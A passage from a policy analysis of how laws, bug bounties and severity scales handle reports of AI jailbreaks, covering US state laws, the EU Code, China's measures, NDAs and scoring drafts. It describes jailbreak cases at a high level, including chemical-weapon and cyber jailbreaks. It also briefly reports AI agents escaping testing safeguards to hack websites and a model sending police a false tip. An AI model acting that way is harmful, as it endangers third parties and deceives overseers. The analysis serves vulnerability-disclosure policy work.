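In California and New York, members of the public can report a critical safety incident through the same system that developers use. The state office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The form must also state why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a researcher with an unused jailbreak would struggle to explain.

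Both laws require a frontier developer to publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with" it whenever it releases a new model. This is the closest either law comes to requiring a reporting channel, but it falls well short of one. A general contact address would probably be enough, and neither law requires anyone to read the messages. The inbox that Barton-Cooper says sent him only an automated reply would seem to comply.

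The EU Code goes somewhat further. Companies that sign it agree to help users and other third parties report serious incidents, either to the company or to the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". They must also look for incidents themselves in places such as news reports, social media and research papers. The Code lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of how to monitor a model after release. Companies must take these examples into account, but they don't have to adopt any particular one.

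The Code's best protections are for independent external evaluators, whom the company selects using published criteria. The company must give them free access to the model and must not retaliate against them for testing it or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. Its disclosure policy may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except where, for example, publishing would materially increase the risk. This is coordinated disclosure with a fixed time limit, but the Code doesn't extend it to anyone who finds a jailbreak without having been selected.

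China has the most demanding rule on reporting channels. Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires providers to set up an easy-to-use portal for complaints and reports, publish how they handle them and how long a reply will take, deal with them promptly, and tell people the outcome. Providers choose their own time limits, but outsiders can check whether they meet the published ones. Article 18 also gives users the right to complain directly to the authorities. The EU Code and the two state laws don't require a company to tell people outside the company who report a problem what it did in response.

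The Chinese portal also serves political censorship. The measures prohibit content that incites subversion of the socialist system or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism and obscenity, so a provider that gets better at handling complaints also gets better at suppressing criticism of the government. But the requirement to reply and report the outcome doesn't depend on this list, so another country could adopt it without the censorship.

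California gives more help to a developer's employees than to outsiders. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. If a company ignored a serious weapons jailbreak, an employee on its safety team could therefore have a stronger legal position than the outside researcher who found it. New York's final act has no such whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

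### A weapons jailbreak that has hurt nobody

Suppose a researcher sends a developer proof that its best model will give detailed help with a chemical weapon, much as Barton-Cooper did in October 2025. The researcher has no plan to build the weapon and, as far as anyone knows, nobody else has used the technique.

In the EU, the developer doesn't have to file a serious-incident report, because no harm has occurred. But if it has signed the Code, its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaking. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and update the report if that explanation no longer holds. The Code lists near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, among the possible reasons for an update.

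It is debatable whether the researcher's test was a near miss. The researcher was never going to hurt anyone, but a terrorist could have used the same technique. Either way, the company may have to update the report. If it told the AI Office that the model was safe because its safeguards block help with weapons, and a researcher has shown that they don't, its justification is seriously flawed. The answer would be different if the jailbreak produced only vague or widely available information.

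Even then, the AI Office might not hear about the jailbreak quickly, because the Code gives the company a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and five business days after approving it internally to share it. A separate part of the Code covers fixing the jailbreak. It requires measures such as strengthening the safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model if the company concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable.

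In California, the developer doesn't have to report the jailbreak to the state, and SB 53 doesn't directly require the developer to fix it. Two other clauses could still matter. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that promises there to fix serious jailbreaks is legally required to do so. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company that had read the researcher's email and then announced that its model could not help with chemical weapons would be taking a legal risk. Unfortunately, this gives the company an incentive to say nothing, which would be legally safer.

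New York's RAISE Act will have the same result from 1 January 2027 because it uses the same definitions and has similar clauses on frameworks and misleading statements.

In China, the developer probably does have to act, even though nobody has been hurt. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the model from generating it, correct the problem by further training or other means, and report it to the authorities. The measures don't mention chemical weapons by name, but they prohibit content that endangers national security or advocates terrorism, so instructions for a chemical weapon would very likely be illegal.

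However, Article 14 also requires providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, for example by suspending their service, and to report them. It has no exception for people who test a model in good faith, so the researcher might be suspended or reported. A careful researcher might therefore avoid the complaints portal, in which case the strictest duty to respond would lead to fewer reports.

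### The 2023 White House pledges

In 2023, before any of the American laws existed, leading AI companies promised the White House, among other voluntary commitments, to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. This commitment covers a researcher's jailbreak better than the state laws do, because a vulnerability can be reported even if it has harmed no one. But the government could not penalize a company that ignored the commitment.

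*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public actions against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, all with at least 60%.

These figures suggest that pledges have some effect, or at least that the companies most involved in safety work do most of what they promised. There is no way to tell which without knowing how the same companies would have behaved without a pledge. The scores also depend on public information, so a company that handled reports well but published nothing about it would score badly. An overall score covers all the commitments, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't measure how likely the company is to answer a researcher's email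 about a jailbreak.

The study found that the pledges were often worded so vaguely that it was unclear what a company had to do, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor progress or inform the public about it. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information what the companies had done. Anthropic's promise of a round-the-clock team has the same two weaknesses.

### Missing counts and the FTC's demands

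No official figures are yet available on how many reports these laws have produced. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, and New York's office from 2028. The summaries will be anonymous and combine all the incidents each office reviewed. Individual reports are exempt from public-records laws. The EU Code places duties on companies but doesn't commit the AI Office to publishing a count, and China's measures don't require one either.

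If California's first figure is zero, it could mean that no serious incident occurred, that developers failed to report, or that incidents occurred but all fell below the threshold of 50 casualties. Whatever the figure is, it will reveal almost nothing about jailbreaks, because developers don't have to report them unless they lead to a disaster.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also sought information by subpoena. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed it was looking into possible consumer protection violations, and cites Axios as reporting that it wanted documents on safety incidents,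 safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also asked for marketing materials.

Most of the incidents behind the investigation were not jailbreaks. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes OpenAI agents that escaped their testing safeguards and hacked government websites and Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Still, a demand for documents about safeguards could well include the jailbreak reports a company received and what its staff did with them, and the FTC can make that demand without showing that 50 people were hurt.

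The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic covers misleading claims about product safety, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This could give voluntary pledges some legal force. If a company advertised round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports but left them unread, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. The agency has not publicly made that argument about a reporting channel, and it would have to investigate each company separately, usually after something had gone wrong.

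## Surveys of reporting channels: what they accept and refuse

Most of these laws let companies decide which outside reports they accept, and most channels for reporting AI flaws exclude jailbreaks. The main exceptions cover biological weapons and hacking. The two leading developers that pay for jailbreaks require finders to keep them secret.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems while designing FLARE-AI, their tool for sending one report to many recipients. Anthropic and Google each ran one of the systems, and OpenAI ran two. Most of the others belonged to security bodies, such as CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, or to public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including several developers. The security researchers among these experts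 tried early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had already found.

Three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Anonymity helps people who find jailbreaks because probing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's terms of use. One of the three anonymous channels, a HackerOne programme, no longer takes reports because Anthropic has replaced it with a newer bug bounty.

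Longpre and colleagues identified five problems with the way these systems work:

- Researchers often don't know which channels exist or which one fits their flaw, and they find the rules on anonymity and publication unclear.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaws and classifies harm in its own way. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories, for example, but accepts only three of them in its bounty.
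- The forms ask for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on that of MITRE, a US research organization.
- Developers rarely seem to share reports with competitors, so a researcher whose flaw affects several companies has to fill in several forms.
- Few systems tell reporters what to do when the evidence itself is illegal to possess, as with child sexual abuse images from a jailbroken image model. Of the 12, only the AI Incident Database offered such guidance.

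Deciding how much information to request is hard because reporters want short forms and recipients want detail. But some forms omit questions that would take seconds to answer. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients told the researchers they need this to decide what to fix first. A jailbreak already on social media is more urgent than one only its finder knows about.

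The survey covers channels for all kinds of AI flaws, so its counts overstate the options for reporting a jailbreak. For example, Google's bounty is among the nine systems that allow public disclosure, but it doesn't accept jailbreaks.

### Why companies refuse jailbreaks

A larger survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. By contrast, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction (copying a model by querying it) accepted reports of that.

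Piao and colleagues think companies accept reports of model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. Unauthorized access to data harms their customers, but the harm from a jailbreak may fall on people who have no relationship with the company, which could be why fewer companies accept reports of jailbreaks.

The companies give other reasons. Google argues in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to fix completely. The argument about sessions comes from ordinary software security, where a flaw is serious if it lets an attacker reach other people's data or accounts. It holds when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not when a user gets help with a weapon, because the victims would be outside the session. Complete fixes are difficult, as other developers also admit, but a report can still lead to a partial fix or help the company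 recognize the technique in use.

Other companies exclude AI flaws because they see them as expected behaviour, cannot reproduce them reliably or see no measurable effect on security. Reproducibility is a fair concern, since the same prompt can produce different answers. A company could address it by setting a minimum success rate. OpenAI already accepts reports of prompt injection, in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

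The survey includes many companies that build products on other developers' models and could not retrain those models. Companies that provide their own models did better, and only 8% of them had no channel. The policies it covers date from August 2025 or earlier, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since opened new programmes.

### The leading developers' rules

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices, compares the bug bounties of nine developers as of 3 June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their programmes in July.

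| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can take part | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
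| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | None, with possible exceptions | Anyone | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google's AI bounty | None | Anyone outside sanctioned countries | $20,000 for other flaws | Finder decides, with advance notice |
| Meta's bounty | None | Anyone | $30,000 for other flaws | After a reasonable time to investigate |
| SpaceXAI's bounty | None | Anyone | $20,000 for other flaws | After the report is closed |

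### Anthropic's open and closed channels

The HackerOne programme that Anthropic launched after Fable 5's return is the most open of these channels for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that researchers can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. They attribute this openness to government pressure after the June shutdown, since Anthropic's biology programme is much more restrictive even though the danger there is at least as great.

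Anthropic's announcement names only Fable 5, so it is unclear whether researchers can use the programme for the newer Fable 5.2. If they can't, the programme will become less useful as customers move to Fable 5.2. Anthropic also didn't promise to publish how many reports it receives or how quickly it deals with them.

For biology, researchers have to apply. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted researchers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the company's most advanced model with the same classifiers as the public version. This lets them test the real safeguards with permission, which outsiders with ordinary accounts lack.

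In return, participants sign an NDA. They may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may publish the data they submit without asking them first.

Anthropic's general bug bounty, for flaws in its code and infrastructure, has friendlier terms. In the May 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find once it has agreed to the timing. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. But the policy excludes jailbreaks from the bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address. It doesn't make clear whether the promises apply to those emails, so someone who reports a jailbreak, even a dangerous one, has less clear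 rights than someone who reports a website bug.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's email address is a partial exception, though Anthropic promises very little in its policy to those who use it. They also describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties as covering CBRN weapons in general, but both companies' published rules specify biology. A researcher who found a chemical weapons jailbreak in Claude, like the one Barton-Cooper found in Grok, would probably have to use the email address.

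### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI (2026) explicitly excluded jailbreaks from the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March 2026. The programme covers AI agents that outsiders can hijack, leaks of the company's own information, and ways to evade account bans or other restrictions. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside these categories if it gives a direct path to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix it.

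That exception is narrower than it sounds. A serious jailbreak might well lead to harm, but many jailbreaks have no single, specific fix, and developers may have to retrain a classifier and then look for variants. OpenAI's example of an excluded jailbreak is one that produces rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine, and few people would object to excluding those. But a researcher who finds a far more dangerous jailbreak cannot tell in advance whether OpenAI will accept it.

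OpenAI's separate bounty for biology began as a temporary contest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required researchers to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, and it accepted applications for two months. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent, moved it to GPT-5.6 and future models, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers who find a jailbreak can now apply at any time instead of having to meet a contest deadline, but they still have to be accepted and sign an NDA.

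OpenAI pays more for the best reports of ordinary software flaws than for jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) covers the new rates, which the company announced in November. The maximum is for exceptional findings, and the usual base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is up to $30,000, less than OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI evidently values jailbreak reports, at least when they fit its test.

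Cyber jailbreaks don't fit that test. OpenAI has no dedicated programme for them comparable to Anthropic's, so someone who finds one in an OpenAI model must rely on the possible exception in the Safety Bug Bounty or on the general form for reporting content. This is the most surprising gap in OpenAI's rules, because so much of the 2026 dispute over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 concerned hacking.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

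Google's AI bounty pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product do something harmful to a user's account or data. It has excluded jailbreaks since at least July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed the exclusion. Google's programme for abuse risks had a different name at the time.

Google prefers to receive jailbreak reports through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two ways of doing this. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or they can fill in a legal form explaining why the content is unlawful in their country. They received no acknowledgement for the thumbs-down, and Google warns people who use the legal form that it may not act on their report. Neither method lets the reporter explain how the jailbreak works, so Google learns about one bad answer but not the technique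 behind it, which might produce thousands.

Meta limits its AI bounty to privacy and security, including attacks that extract a model's training data. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors" in its summary of the company's progress, but reports in its detailed comparison that they are restricted to privacy and security issues. The detailed comparison is probably more reliable because it describes the programme's scope, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that Meta excludes jailbreaks.

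SpaceXAI tells people to email model problems to its safety team. Barton-Cooper sent that address his report on Grok, which concerned a chemical weapon, and received only the automated reply. The company reports that its bounty program for ordinary security flaws usually assesses a submission within about a day, which is less time than Barton-Cooper spent waiting for a person to answer, and resolves it within about three weeks.

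The Future of Life Institute found no public bug bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The first three are Chinese, so outsiders may still be able to use the complaints portals that China's Interim Measures require.

### The case against non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the NDAs. In their view, a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak must either agree never to discuss it without permission or stay outside the official programmes. Many people who stay outside publish their jailbreaks on X, where criminals can copy them. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, or a government.

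Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who reviewed Amazon's findings, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They also cite Hacker News users who criticized OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty for requiring an NDA, including one who was interested in the work but thought the requirement was a lot to ask. These comments show that the terms put some people off, but not how many skilled researchers refuse to take part. Neither company has published figures on this.

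The best argument for secrecy is that it prevents criminals from copying a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument but object to secrecy that continues after the fix, which they think mainly protects the developer's reputation.

A developer could reasonably argue for withholding the exact prompts for longer, because even after a jailbreak is fixed, a small variation might work or another company's model might have the same weakness. But that doesn't justify permanently barring a researcher from telling the public that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the fix took, and it is an even weaker reason to stop the researcher from warning the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this compromise, in which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe their work in general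 terms after the fix or after a set period, and could notify governments and other affected developers.

Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept jailbreaks without a permanent NDA. The same terms might not be safe for biology, where a leaked answer might be harder to contain than a leaked exploit that software companies can patch. But that risk is mainly a reason to keep the answers secret, which the proposed compromise would do.

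### Companies grading their own flaws

Developers also decide how serious each reported jailbreak is. Anthropic grades submissions to its biology bounty at its sole discretion, and OpenAI decides whether to pay for a partial success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to understate the severity of reported jailbreaks, because a successful universal jailbreak undermines their safety claims. They add that a jailbreak one developer considers critical might barely interest another.

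Companies also have an incentive to take reports seriously, because a developer that dismisses a dangerous jailbreak may face a scandal later. Most outside experts agreed with Anthropic's rating of Amazon's finding, so a company's own grade is not always too low. But researchers have no way to check the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could still overrule the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

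Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is public, and assessors may raise the calculated score but not lower it. However, they also choose the numbers that go into the calculation, so a company could play down a finding by choosing numbers that understate it.

### Legal risk for researchers and companies

Probing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies, which can put researchers at risk before they find anything to report. Many software companies address a similar problem with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

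The higher figure is only partly reassuring, because a safe harbour normally covers only research that the policy allows, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Meta protects only researchers who comply fully with its terms, and Anthropic decides for itself whether someone acted in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer suing a person who reported a jailbreak, so a suspended account is probably the more likely penalty. That could still deter an independent researcher who needs the model for other work from reporting a jailbreak.

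Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid replying to reports for legal reasons. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that when a developer documents its model's risks, it creates evidence that could help someone sue it for negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but retreated after public criticism.

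OpenAI's testimony shows that liability matters to at least one developer, but it is not evidence that any company has ignored a report to avoid liability. Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy. The researcher keeps a copy of the email, and an automated reply proves it arrived, so a company that did nothing could look worse in court than one that investigated.

### Google's argument about long-term work

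Google has given a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says a system built around individual reports and quick fixes is unsuitable because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

Both positions have some support. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of Amazon's report, so a single finding can lead to a fairly quick fix. But developers and testers also expect to find further jailbreaks after each fix, and making models robust in general will take much longer. Google's argument is a good reason not to rely on a reporting programme alone, but it isn't a reason to go without one, since engineers working on the long-term problem also need examples of successful jailbreaks.

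Google might have a stronger case on staff workload. An open jailbreak channel could attract thousands of trivial reports, and staff would have to read them to find the few that matter. Developers can reduce this work by accepting reports only on certain subjects, as Anthropic does with cyber jailbreaks, or by requiring evidence that the technique works on several dangerous requests.

### The Safety Index grades

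In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+. Its panel of seven experts graded the companies in six areas, including Risk Assessment, which covers bug bounties.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
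| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table but C+ in one passage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C, which also fits how the institute converted the other companies' scores into letters.

The Risk Assessment grades that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite in their discussion of jailbreak reporting are weak evidence about reporting channels. Bounties are one of six indicators in that area. The others include testing for dangerous capabilities and independent review, and each reviewer chose how to weight them all. Google DeepMind received the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, even though Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty and the other two pay for some of them. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect Anthropic's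 cyber programme or OpenAI's larger bio bounty.

### What happens after a report arrives

A survey of policies and forms can show who may report a jailbreak and on what terms, but not whether anybody reads the report or fixes the flaw. SpaceXAI's policies provided a route for reporting Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, but he learned how little response he would get only when he used it. His experience is a single case from 2025, and the company may handle other reports differently.

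Promises about response times have the same limitation. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies mentioning AI flaws included a commitment on how the company would respond, about twice the share among other policies. They studied the written policies and didn't submit reports to check whether the companies kept these commitments. Researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI did report real flaws, but they were testing the form for confusing questions and missing options.

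Surveys of formal channels also miss the informal ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. A developer with a poor public form may therefore still respond well to researchers it knows, and even an excellent form may not get strangers a prompt reply. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release and has better access than almost any independent researcher. By his account, developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

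## Theory: severity scores and response time

A reporting channel could reduce harm by helping a developer separate dangerous reports from trivial ones and by shortening how long a dangerous jailbreak stays usable. Developers have drafted severity scores to help with sorting, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time a faster reply can save.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

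In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
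- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

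The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, then can raise that level but not lower it. The assessor might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A jailbreak is CJS-0 if it produces a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (an old way of attacking databases) taken from common tutorials. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

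Anthropic separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends partly on how much the attacker has to know about language models. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the gain is lower because the attacker still needs the expert.

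Adding the scores can put very different jailbreaks on the same level. Suppose one jailbreak gives expert-level help against a single target but is hard to use and find, so it scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. Another gives slight help with a few tasks and is slightly easier to use and find, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Both total 4, although the expert-level help is probably much more dangerous. Anthropic's draft relies on the assessor to notice this and raise the level.

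### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines somebody jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this flaw.

Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the Log4Shell flaw at the time. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker a new capability and gets a more serious rating. A third version is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three versions, and the rating drops in the third because the attacker now has other ways to find the flaw.

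A severity rating can go out of date, because capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, while discoverability can jump from 0 to the full score on the day a finder posts a technique online. A developer that rated a confidential report as moderate on Friday might have to treat it as urgent on Saturday. This is one of the better arguments for having staff on duty at weekends, provided they recheck old reports as well as reading new ones.

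### Scoring Amazon's finding

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and most of the disagreement is about capability gain. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If so, the capability gain is zero or very close to it, and a score of zero would make the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of the other axes.

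Officials believed that the jailbreak gave access to unusually dangerous abilities. If they were right, the capability gain could be as high as 4, and the other three scores would count:

| Axis | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, so scoring stops | Up to 4 |
| Breadth | Not needed | Above 0 if the technique works on several kinds of flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Probably low |
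| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 if only Amazon had the technique, much higher if a Chinese-linked group was using it |

The low score for ease of weaponization comes from Katie Moussouris's reading of Amazon's paper. In a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, she writes that the researchers needed a "multistep and manual process" to turn the model's output into scripts. But Anthropic's definition covers skill with language models as well as human effort, and the researchers' requests were ordinary ones that took no special prompting skill, so another assessor might give a higher score.

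Moussouris criticised the government by warning that a fix would weaken the model for defence. Under Anthropic's draft, that warning could count against Anthropic, because an assessor may raise the severity level of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. But if the capability gain is zero, there is little danger to justify a higher level.

With the scale, both sides in the June dispute would have known what to test, though it would not have settled the dispute. They could have run the same tasks on other available models, then tried the technique on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic has published results for the first test. The second matters more for the officials' case because they were worried about what else the technique might unlock.

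Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a technique that would probably score as informational on the company's own severity scale. This was a sensible way to get its model back online, but it shows that a low score doesn't always determine how a company responds.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the framework. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company had helped write it.

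The framework also has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The assessor combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the result in either direction, so the framework should separate expert-level help from slight, easily obtained help better than a plain sum would.

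A jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, including those on the black market. For example, criminals can already pay for an attack that floods a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that gets a model to help with an ordinary one adds little. The jailbreak would score higher if it enabled a more powerful attack than the ones for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring 0 can still be harmful, and that developers should still deal with it through their usual policies and security practices.

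A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. This works for a powerful model, but a weak model with no safeguards might still be worse than free hacking tools, so the same jailbreak would seem to fit the descriptions of both 0 and 3. The score should presumably be 0, since the framework is about what an attacker gains, but the Forum could use the comment period to make this explicit.

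A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, special infrastructure or privileged access. The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 might get a low score because AISI's testers had inside information that ordinary attackers lack. That score would be reasonable only until somebody found the same techniques without that information.

### The four axes from CNAS

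The CNAS proposal, published on 26 June before either industry draft, also has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three closely match axes in the industry scales. The exception, depth, rates whether a jailbreak works for a single question, for a longer conversation, or for an AI agent that carries out a long task by itself.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
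|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of task it survives | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| Subjects covered | Cyber | Cyber | Any |
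| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | Low to critical | No formula |

Depth is worth adding to a severity score because serious cyberattacks usually take many exchanges, and a jailbreak that stops working after one answer may be of little use. But a shallow jailbreak may soon be extended. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single questions within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. An assessor should therefore be careful about rating a jailbreak low only because the first report shows a single answer.

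CNAS doesn't combine its axes into a number. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from different companies and then judge the risk. Depending on the result, the response could range from a patch to limiting the model to users with verified identities or cutting off public access. If the main danger was to particular computer systems, the government could also help their owners protect them.

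### Who should give the scores

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies have a reason to understate severity, and this applies especially to capability gain. A score of 0 there ends the process, so the company never has to justify its other scores. A company could also choose a comparison favorable to itself, such as an obscure tool that does the same job only when an expert uses it.

Outsiders can check this score more easily than most other scores. If a company states which tools it used for comparison, an independent tester can run the same task on them. The company could keep the jailbreak secret and publish only the comparison, although it might have to describe the task in general terms if the output was dangerous.

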